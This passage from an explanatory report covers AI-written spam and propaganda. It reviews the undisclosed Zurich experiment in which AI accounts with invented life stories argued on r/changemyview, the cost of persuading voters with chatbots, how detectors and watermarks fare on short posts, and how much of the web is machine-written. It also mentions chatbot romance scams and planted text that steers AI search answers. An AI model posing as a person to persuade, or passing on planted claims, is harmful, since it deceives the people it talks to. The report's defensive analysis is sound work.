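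The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told users in April 2025. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, and that they would have refused permission. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

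The researchers apologised for breaking the rules. They argued that people had to be unaware, as they would be with a real manipulator, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. Willison quotes the moderators' reply that "it has not been done before" was no excuse. The researchers then decided not to publish, and *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) remained a draft.

The withdrawn figures come to one delta for every 13 comments. They support the modest conclusion that machine-written comments from invented people can win arguments with unsuspecting strangers. They are a poor guide to persuasion elsewhere, because people come to this forum to have their views challenged. A delta also records only what someone conceded that day, and there is no sign that anyone checked whether the new opinion lasted. Some of the persuasion may have come from the accounts' made-up life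 stories, which a human liar could also have used.

The experiment says even less about reach. The accounts posted about 15 comments a day between them, on a forum that gets about 7,000.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined the two halves of the formula. They started with two survey experiments, in which a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive. In the first, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by about 13 points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside a survey. The cost of each persuaded voter is

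cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person.

The researchers priced the video at $50 per thousand showings, a figure campaign professionals gave them for the 2024 election. To price the chatbot, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and later ads that also offered $1 for doing so. They also priced conversations on Prolific, the survey platform.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
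|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. Nearly all the other spending went toward getting people to talk to it, so a free model would have lowered the $74 only to about $73.

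The chatbot's advantage depends on the assumption that it would keep its whole effect outside a survey, while the video would keep only 1%. People pay less attention to ads in ordinary life than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific. They also count anyone who changed their mind about one policy as a "persuaded voter", even though that person may still vote the same way.

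The researchers thought the main obstacle for chatbots was scale, because people have to choose to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the ad to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would persuade an estimated 57,000. That estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

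Even on the most pessimistic assumption about video, a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, or five for every 10,000 who see the ad, compared with 4.4 for the chatbot ad on Meta. The chatbot has a much larger effect on each participant, but that doesn't quite make up for how few people agree to participate. A campaign can also show the same people a video again without asking them to do anything.

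Newer models are more persuasive, but they haven't lowered the cost of recruiting people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If this advantage lasted for weeks, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

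An operator who can join an existing discussion avoids the recruitment cost. At the earlier price of $0.107 for a reviewed post and $0.10 for an account, the r/changemyview comments would have cost about $1.40 per delta. Longer comments would cost more, but even at five times the price, a delta would cost only $7. Neither figure is comparable with $48 for a change of mind that lasts five weeks, and few places have many people who ask strangers to challenge their views. Still, the estimate suggests that covert accounts have a cost advantage over an open campaign wherever people already answer strangers.

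### The argument from attention and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that a larger supply of misinformation would spread further only if people wanted more than they could already find. Misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group, whose members tended to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, consumed most of it. This group already had plenty to read, and AI would not give other people more time to read misinformation.

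They argued similarly that higher-quality misinformation makes little difference to people who never see it, and that AI can also help reliable news outlets improve their work. Because reliable news is so much more common, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. They wrote that the bottleneck for personalised messages was the cost of reaching people, which AI text does not change.

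*Don't Panic Yet* applies the argument to the 2024 elections, where the predicted flood of AI deception did not have the expected effect. It also cites field experiments that make the survey results look less alarming. In one, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with a tiny effect on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

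These experiments are good evidence against the idea that more messages automatically change more votes, but they tested ads, not nine-minute conversations. The argument about supply is also strongest where people already have plenty to read. Simon and colleagues note that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. A propagandist writing in Swahili, as CopyCop's operators now do, may face a shortage of material, which a model can fill.

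They also set aside chatbots that befriend people and later mislead them, because the idea was "entirely speculative" in 2023. Scammers have since built something close to it. OpenAI describes a fake dating service, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to keep up the romance and demand payments. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though that estimate relies on the scammers' own messages. The scammers still had to find their victims through paid social media ads, and OpenAI considers those ads a key reason for the scam's success.

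### Campaigns that need few readers

The argument from attention applies to mass audiences, which some campaigns don't need. Fifteen added comments a day would go mostly unnoticed on a forum that gets 7,000, but they would make up almost a quarter of the discussion on a forum that gets 50. A few fake members could make an unusual opinion look normal, or a product look popular. So far the evidence from small forums is mostly about spam and extra work for moderators, and there are no good measurements of whether members changed their minds.

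Harassment needs even fewer readers, because the victim may be the only one who matters. The Chinese "cyber special operations" relied partly on harassment, but it is not clear that language models contributed much to it. The content that OpenAI matched to these operations did not appear to come from its models. Language models could still let the same staff threaten more people in more languages.

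Text aimed at AI search tools avoids the limit on attention in a different way, because one planted comment can influence many answers. Millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Demand still matters, because a planted claim reaches only people who ask a related question. But these people want an answer and aren't particularly looking for misinformation, unlike the committed partisans that Simon and colleagues had in mind.

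## How machine-written campaigns are detected, and at what cost

Defenders can look for signs of a machine-written campaign in the text, the behaviour of the accounts that post it, and the prompts that produced it. Anyone can examine the text. Outsiders can also see an account's public posts, links and followers, but only the platform can see everything the account does, including login times and locations. Only the provider of a hosted model can see the prompts, and only if the campaign's operator uses that model.

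### How software recognises machine text

A classifier gives each post a score and labels it machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written posts that the classifier labels machine-written, but the classifier then misses more machine-written posts.

Some classifiers use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to produce words to which they assign a high probability. Binoculars, a free detector, does this by comparing the predictions of two related models. Other classifiers, including the commercial detector Pangram, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing.

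One predictable word proves nothing, so a detector of the Binoculars type has to average over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the number of tokens it needs:

(1/ρ) × [(z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much the scores vary from token to token. z₀ and z₁ depend on the error rates the defender will accept. z₀ is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%, and z₁ is 0.84 for catching 80% of machine text. The last term, ρ (rho), is below 1 when neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information.

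In the paper's simulated example, the two averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart and ρ is 0.54. The detector needs 298 tokens, more than seven times the length of a 40-token post. Because the formula squares the gap between the averages, a detector that doubled the gap would need about 75 tokens.

Short posts also make thresholds unreliable. Scores for human-written posts vary more when the detector averages over fewer words, so more of those posts cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan used 200-token passages to set a threshold for Binoculars that should wrongly flag 5% of human text. The same threshold flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. Setting a separate threshold for each length fixes this, but the detector then misses most short machine text.

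### Accuracy on short posts

The table combines results from three studies. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on machine text from two small open-weight models, using a separate threshold for each text length. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on text from four larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The rows for under 50 words cover their reviews and blog posts. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words, using basic prompts to generate the machine text.

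| Detector | Length of text | Machine text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10 tokens | 11% | 6% |
| Binoculars | 50 tokens | 22% | 5% |
| Binoculars | 200 tokens | 59% | 7% |
| GPTZero | Under 50 words | 80–100% | 2–3% |
| Pangram | Under 50 words | 93–100% | 0–2.5% |
| GPTZero | About 500 words | 99% | 0% |
| Pangram | About 500 words | 100% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | About 500 words | Over 99% | 4% |

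The commercial detectors seem to get far more information from each word than Binoculars does, though the studies used different texts. The results for texts under 50 words are based on only about 160 human-written passages. In their main test, Jabarian and Imas also chose the threshold that worked best on the passages they were testing, which a forum could not do for new posts.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts. But only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, and a detector that wrongly flags 6% of human-written Reddit posts would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 50 right.

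Tests on social media posts are less encouraging. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets about 11 controversial subjects, such as abortion and Brexit. GPTZero's accuracy on tweets from ordinary models ranged from 62% to 97%, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would score 50%. Both software and human readers are less accurate on text from models that an operator has adapted to its own purposes.

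Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that detection is hard partly because realistic training data is lacking. They had models write replies in the style of real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and trained classifiers on the results. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

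Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on these posts. The best new classifier scored 0.97 overall and 0.92 on posts under 50 characters. But it scored only 0.71 on tweets from fox8, the cryptocurrency network that Yang and Menczer found in 2023. A detector can do much worse on a real campaign than on the kind of text it was trained on.

In July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack introduced a Pangram scan that lets readers check text for AI writing, as McPhee (2026) reported in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*. The scan works only on text longer than 100 words, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*, so it can't check a 40-token post, which has only about 30 words.

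### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds to text as the model writes it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the green words.

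If half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%, a 40-token post would contain about 26 green tokens instead of the expected 20. Unwatermarked text reaches 26 by chance about 4% of the time, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate could not flag the post. A 200-token post would contain about 130 green tokens instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

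Recent tests also show that watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the detector for Google's SynthID-Text watermark caught 39% of marked 200-token texts and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) recognised its watermark in 25% to 33% of 50-token texts and about half of 100-token texts. A design in *Look It Up* (2026) did much better. For most of the models tested, its detector recovered a hidden code from nearly all 127-token texts, which suggests that the best watermarks may soon work on longer social media posts.

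Even a better watermark wouldn't help detect an operator who runs an open-weight model without one. Because a provider's watermark is in all of the text it generates, it also can't be used to tell a propagandist from any other customer.

### Whether people can tell

In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, 2,340 people in the UK tried to tell machine-written election disinformation from human-written examples. Each participant labelled news articles, account biographies, posts and replies, half of them written by a single model and half by humans. Participants judged text from Llama 3 to be human 62% of the time and text from Gemini 59% of the time, in both cases more often than the human-written text shown beside it.

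The more often participants accepted a model's text as human, the more often they labelled real human text as machine-written. Participants probably expected an even mix, which explains part of this, but the same suspicion could harm honest members of a forum. Age, education and politics made little difference to how well people did. Models that produced repetitive text fooled fewer people, but repetition was easier to notice in the experiment than it would be on a forum, because participants saw 15 texts from the same model at each stage.

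In Dawkins and colleagues' study, 250 people recruited online did slightly better than chance at telling machine-written tweets from human ones. They correctly labelled 61% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from an ordinary version of GPT-4o.

Experience with language models seems to help people recognize machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect such text accurately. Jabarian and Imas doubt that these people could screen the volume of text that platforms receive. A minute of a moderator's time cost $0.25 in the earlier example, while Pangram charged about $0.0016 to scan a short passage.

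### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written spam. A detector that catches 90% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts would flag 90 spam posts and 99 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

If b is the share of posts that are spam, t the share of spam the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

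bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

The table applies this to other cases, again for 10,000 posts.

| Spam among all posts | Spam caught | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 |
| 1% | 22% | 5% | 22 | 495 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 |

The fourth row uses Binoculars' results for 50-token texts. In the last row, nine flags in ten would be correct because the false positive rate is 0.1%, but only a very large test could establish a rate that low. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, and even that result only makes a true rate above about 0.6% unlikely.

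False positive rates also tend to be higher outside the test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of benchmark text flagged more than that on real web pages, though the paper's method somewhat overstates the error. Janga and Zhan used one threshold for 50-token passages of every kind, and found that a simple detector wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia text but less than 1% of news. They also cite research showing that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. The false positive rate for a particular group of forum members can therefore be much higher than the average.

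Even a post correctly labelled as machine-written may not be spam, because many people use a model to fix their grammar or translate a comment. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), commercial detectors labelled 32% to 65% of human-written texts as machine-written after a model had made extremely minor edits. If 10% of the honest posts in the example came from a model, a perfect detector of machine text would flag 990 honest posts along with the 100 spam posts, and only 9% of the flagged posts would be spam.

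A moderator can correct these mistakes by reading the flagged posts. Scanning all 10,000 posts at Pangram's price would cost $16, and spending a minute on each of the 189 flagged posts in the first example would cost about $47, compared with $2,500 to read every post. Scanning and review together would cost about $0.70 for each spam post found, while the spammer would have paid less than a cent to write all 100 spam posts with GPT-6 Luna.

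### Judging accounts instead of posts

An account with many posts gives a classifier much more text. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the posts from each account, which raised the AUC of one of their classifiers from 0.72 on single fox8 tweets to 0.99 on whole accounts. With only 20 posts per account, it still reached about 0.97. Twenty posts of 40 tokens each contain 800 tokens, well above the 298 in Janga and Zhan's example.

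These results may overstate how well detection works on today's campaigns, because the fox8 accounts were unusually easy to spot and newer models write better. Averaging across posts also can't help a person whose normal style resembles a model's, since the classifier will make the same mistake on every post. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

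Investigators can also detect fake accounts without analyzing their writing. An operator who needs hundreds of accounts often registers many at about the same time, as with the five Bluesky accounts that impersonated a Chinese dissident. Software may post from all the accounts on the same schedule. The accounts usually have to promote the same product, website or candidate. New accounts with no audience often follow and repost one another to look popular. These patterns remain even if a language model words every message differently.

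Investigators look for such patterns by comparing accounts. Suppose two people each share ten links a month, chosen at random from 10,000 equally popular pages. On average, they would have 0.01 links in common, so two accounts that share five of the same links are very unlikely to be independent. In practice, some links are more popular than others, and thousands of strangers may share the day's biggest story, so investigators give more weight to obscure links and to accounts that repeatedly share the same ones within minutes of each other.

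Comparing accounts with each other works better than looking for robotic behaviour in each one. Older bot detectors relied heavily on signs such as a high posting rate or unusually regular activity, and Trokhymovych and colleagues consider these detectors ineffective against sophisticated bots that use language models. But shared links were enough for Yang and Menczer to map the fox8 network.

Olejnik suggests that keeping exactly the same tone and opinions in every discussion could be another clue that an account is automated. Nobody has shown how often this would wrongly flag a real person with fixed opinions.

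Platforms vary widely in how well they detect these campaigns. Reddit hid most of the University of Zurich's experimental accounts within two weeks, although it is not clear which signals it used to detect them. X seems not to have suspended any accounts in the pro-Trump network before the Clemson researchers exposed it.

### The risk to genuine activists

Ordinary political groups coordinate too. A union might ask 500 members to share a petition at noon on the day of a vote. Some will open an account just to take part, most will post the same link within an hour, and many will repost their friends. These are the same signals that expose a fake network, but each account belongs to a real person who means what they post.

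A platform can sometimes tell whether a group of accounts belongs to one operator or to separate people campaigning together. It can use evidence that outside researchers usually can't see, such as one device logging in to 200 accounts. But shared equipment can be misleading, since members of a real campaign may all post from the same office.

The false positive rate is also harder to measure for coordination than for text. Researchers can collect posts from before 2020 and be confident that people wrote them, as Jabarian and Imas did, but they have no comparable way to collect groups of accounts known to be genuine. If they test a method only on networks that platforms have already removed, they learn how many it catches but not how many real movements it would flag.

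Wrongly flagging a network can also do more harm than wrongly flagging one comment, which may hide only that comment. A mistake about a network could silence hundreds of people just before a vote. In such cases, a platform could delay action on the accounts until someone has looked at the private evidence, or stop recommending their posts in the meantime. Both options give a real propagandist more time.

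### Matching prompts to public posts

A model's provider can see how an operator produced the text. When OpenAI's investigators suspect a ChatGPT account, they can search social media for sentences that ChatGPT wrote for it, as they did with the Fish Food tweets. Once they find the social media accounts that posted those sentences, they can look for others that share their links or repost them.

The user's own descriptions can be just as useful. OpenAI found public material that matched the status reports on China's "cyber special operations". ChatGPT had apparently not written most of this material, so a search for ChatGPT's output would have missed most of it.

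This kind of evidence largely avoids the false positives that text classifiers produce. Many people ask for help with a political tweet, but very few ask for several versions that then appear under different names. A company that writes for several legitimate clients could still look suspicious, so investigators also need to find out who controls the accounts.

Providers miss some campaigns, and OpenAI needed tips from other companies to find AkiraBot and No Bell. A provider also can't tell whether a user who asks for one comment at a time is part of a campaign unless the posts appear together elsewhere.

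Only the operator of a privately run model has a record of the prompts. Olejnik therefore recommends that defenders focus less on restricting access to models and more on campaigns and the systems that coordinate them.

One employee can still expose an operation. OpenAI learned about the Chinese police teams' work because one person edited reports in ChatGPT, even though the teams apparently preferred open-weight models.

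### The cost of checking an article

Checking whether an article is true costs a defender more than checking whether a machine wrote it. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of producing false or misleading news with the cost of checking it. Seven models wrote 5,880 articles on 60 topics, some invented and some based on real reports. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web and checked the articles' claims.

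| Model that wrote the article | Cost to write | Cost to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.67 cents | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 cents | 16.87 cents | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 cents | 17.89 cents | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

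The ratio of 169 compares a very cheap model for writing with a mid-priced model for checking. In the Claude row, where both models come from the same family, checking costs 13 times as much as writing. That is probably a better estimate of how much harder checking is, but a propagandist can choose the cheapest model that does the job.

Web searches made up almost two-thirds of the checking cost, at an assumed price of 2.5 cents each. Replacing the checker with a model that cost a thirtieth as much would only lower the average checking cost from 17.86 cents to about 11.7 cents, unless searches became cheaper too. A company with its own search engine could presumably check articles for much less.

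A person who spent an hour checking one article at $15 an hour would cost more than 80 times as much as the agent. But the agent could only search public information, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or private records. Misleading articles can also be mostly true. The agent found support for between 25% and 83% of the claims in articles that the models had rewritten from real reports, depending on the type of request.

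### Checking claims or removing accounts

Defenders would spend far less checking each of a campaign's claims once than checking every post separately. Checking the Clemson network's 130,000 replies at 17.86 cents each would cost about $23,000, compared with roughly $120 for the operator's accounts and text at late 2026 prices. But a campaign usually repeats a few claims in many different words, so a fact-checker only has to investigate each claim once. GPT-6 Luna could then compare 1,000 short posts with the checked claim for about 7 cents. It would make some mistakes, but the cost of checking would depend mostly on the number of claims and hardly at all on the number of posts.

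Fact-checkers can also ignore most of what a machine produces. A false story with four views does little harm, and an article about it might give it a larger audience. Operation Overload emailed journalists to try to get them to write about stories they would otherwise have ignored.

Spam and astroturfing deceive readers about who is posting, so a platform can remove the accounts without judging whether the posts are true. Fact-checking often doesn't catch this deception, because a political comment may be true and a claim that an app helped somebody manage their cholesterol can't be checked against a database.

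Removing a network also costs money. If two analysts each spent a week investigating the Clemson network at $50 an hour, the investigation would cost $4,000, or about three cents per post, a sixth of the price of an automated fact-check. But if new accounts worked equally well, the operator could replace all 686 for about $110, far less than the platform would have spent.

The balance shifts towards the platform when accounts take time or money to build up. If each account had taken $10 to prepare, the operator would have lost almost $7,000. Once the platform has software that recognises the network's links or registration pattern, it can also remove the next thousand accounts at little extra cost. Removing accounts therefore works best when a platform does it early and repeatedly, and when replacements can't reach readers straight away.

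Newspapers and fact-checkers can't remove anyone's account, so they can do little except check claims. Small forums can ban accounts but can't see what the same operator does elsewhere unless they share information, as the Mastodon servers did about mrfr.

Propaganda websites require another approach because their operators own them. A social media platform can block links to a site, and a search engine can stop showing it. Either step covers every article on the site, including future ones, but the operator can move to a new domain for about $10.

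## How much machine-written spam and propaganda there is

Researchers can study how much machine-written spam and propaganda there is by counting exposed campaigns or by estimating what share of a sample of posts a model wrote. Counting campaigns is easier, but it can't produce a total.

### Why exposed campaigns don't add up

Careless operators get caught more often than careful ones. Investigators found the fox8 network, for example, because its accounts posted a language model's refusal messages. The number of known cases rises when more investigators look, even if the number of campaigns stays the same.

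OpenAI says it disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that count includes hacking, scams and state surveillance as well as covert influence. Only two of the seven case studies in its October 2025 report are about influence operations. A network can be one person with a few accounts or a team of hundreds, so the count doesn't measure how many posts they made.

OpenAI sees only the use of its own models. Adding up several companies' counts would still miss privately run models and would count some operators twice. For example, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the actor behind one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Providers also have to decide what to count, because many requests that may look suspicious, such as translating a text or building a website, are usually innocent.

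Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two incomplete catches. If two companies each exposed 40 networks and ten were the same, this method would give a total of 40 × 40 / 10 = 160. But it assumes that the companies search independently and that all networks are equally easy to find. Companies share leads, as Meta did with OpenAI over No Bell, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both companies may also miss operators who run their own models.

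Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they can have an interest in the subject, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it reported on covert criticism of data centres. A company has more reason to look for campaigns against its own industry than for equally large campaigns about, say, farming. Even if every published case is accurate, together they would give a distorted picture of what propagandists write about.

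Fact-checkers' records have similar problems. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They call the collection a snapshot, and 71 of them concerned politics, which fact-checkers follow closely. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a part in only 33 of the 112 and almost certain in another 13. The number of these suspected cases that involved AI could therefore be anywhere from 33 to 112.

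### Estimating a share with an imperfect detector

A random sample avoids the problem of counting only what people catch. The researcher runs a detector on the sample and then corrects for its mistakes. The posts it flags are a mixture of machine-written posts that it caught and human-written posts that it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

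Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

The Rogan–Gladen adjustment estimates the true share of machine-written posts by correcting for a detector's errors. If a detector flags 4% of posts, catches 80% of machine text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, the true share is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. The table shows how the result changes with the error rates.

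| Flagged share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 80% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 80% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 60% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 80% | 1% | 49.4% |
| 40% | 80% | 3% | 48.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 2% | 65.5% |

When machine text is rare, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate can halve the estimate. If the true false positive rate were 4%, the first four rows would be consistent with no machine text. The false positive rate has little effect on the estimate when machine text is common, and the main uncertainty is then how much of it the detector misses.

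Researchers usually measure the false positive rate on text from before ChatGPT. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, used papers from 2020 to 2022. It also assumed that the detector missed no machine-written text. Making the same assumption in the worked example would lower the estimate from 2.6% to 2.0%.

A detector's false positive rate on old text may not hold for new text, however. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found that their detector scored Reddit posts from 2024 and 2025 as slightly less machine-written than posts from 2021 and 2022. Reddit is very unlikely to have had less machine text after ChatGPT than before it. The way people write, or the mix of posts long enough to score, had probably changed, in which case a false positive rate from 2021 would be wrong for 2025.

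### Machine-written web pages

The largest recent estimate covers the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The estimates are based on a sample of 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, captured between January 2019 and August 2026. The study used two detectors, Open Pangram and, for English pages, Binoculars, and corrected for false positives and false negatives separately for different languages and types of site.

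Pages on obscure sites were more likely to contain machine text: 27.5% did on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. Much of this text is therefore on pages that probably have few readers.

A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but got a much lower figure. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, without correcting for the detector's errors. The detector had flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021. If that was its false positive rate and the true share was 24%, it would have caught a little under 40% of machine-written pages. That is possible if many pages were only lightly edited with AI, but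 the samples also differed.

Both figures include old pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that dated pages are not a random sample. If a third of new pages are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole web will keep rising towards a third even if AI use stops growing.

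*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites that were mostly machine-written. It combined scores from the Binoculars detector across 15 pages per site, which reduced the false positive rate to 0.12% in the paper's tests. By its estimate, 20.9% of the sites archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The 20.9% figure is a lower bound, according to the paper, because the detector misses text from the newest models. The estimate covers only sites with at least 15 pages of suitable English prose, about 9% of those sampled.

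### Posts on Reddit, Medium, Quora and LinkedIn

The newest figures for social media come from Pangram, an AI-detection company. Users of its browser extension agreed to share the results for posts they saw between April and June 2026. PPC Land puts the total at 1,002,627 posts. The table shows the share that Pangram judged fully machine-written, as reported by The Decoder.

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
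|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

This isn't a random sample of posts or of users. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the results were probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post machine text (404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). The results could also be too high, if people install the extension because their feeds are full of such text. Pangram sells detection, so it benefits from finding more machine text. It estimates its false positive rate at one in 10,000. If the rate were 1% on short Reddit posts, the 3% in the table would fall to about 2%, while LinkedIn's figures would barely change.

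In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false positives, they used a very strict threshold and only scored texts of at least 250 tokens, which left about nine million comments. They concluded that machine text was marginal on Reddit overall. The highest monthly share was about 8.5%, on r/teenagers in February 2023, and they suggest that curiosity about a new tool was one reason. In the discussion subreddits, which included obvious targets for propaganda such as r/politics and r/changemyview, the monthly share never exceeded 1.3%. The study could have missed much of the machine-written propaganda there, because a strict threshold misses a lot of machine text and most propaganda comments are far shorter than 250 tokens.

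An earlier study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), collected about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit and compared the platforms using one detector. The data run from January 2022 to October 2024 for Medium and Quora, and to July 2024 for Reddit. The last column of the table applies the formula to the study's final figures, assuming a detection rate of 98%, about the detector's accuracy on its test data.

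| Platform | Flagged at the start | Flagged at the end | False positive rate | Corrected share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% | 36.6% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% | 38.9% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% |

On Reddit, the detector flagged fewer posts in January 2022 than its false positive rate predicts, so that rate must have been too high for those posts. Using a false positive rate of 1.31% instead raises the corrected share from 0.8% to 1.2%. Either way, Reddit had far less machine text than Medium or Quora. Medium's lower figure in Pangram's data doesn't mean that its share fell after 2024. Sun and colleagues trained their detector to flag even text that a model had only polished, and they sampled what people published, not what readers saw.

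These surveys provide little evidence about very short posts. Pangram's figures cover only texts of at least 50 words, so they would leave out the ten-word comments that the Philippine marketing company wrote and the 13-word product recommendations that can change an AI search tool's answer.

### Spam email

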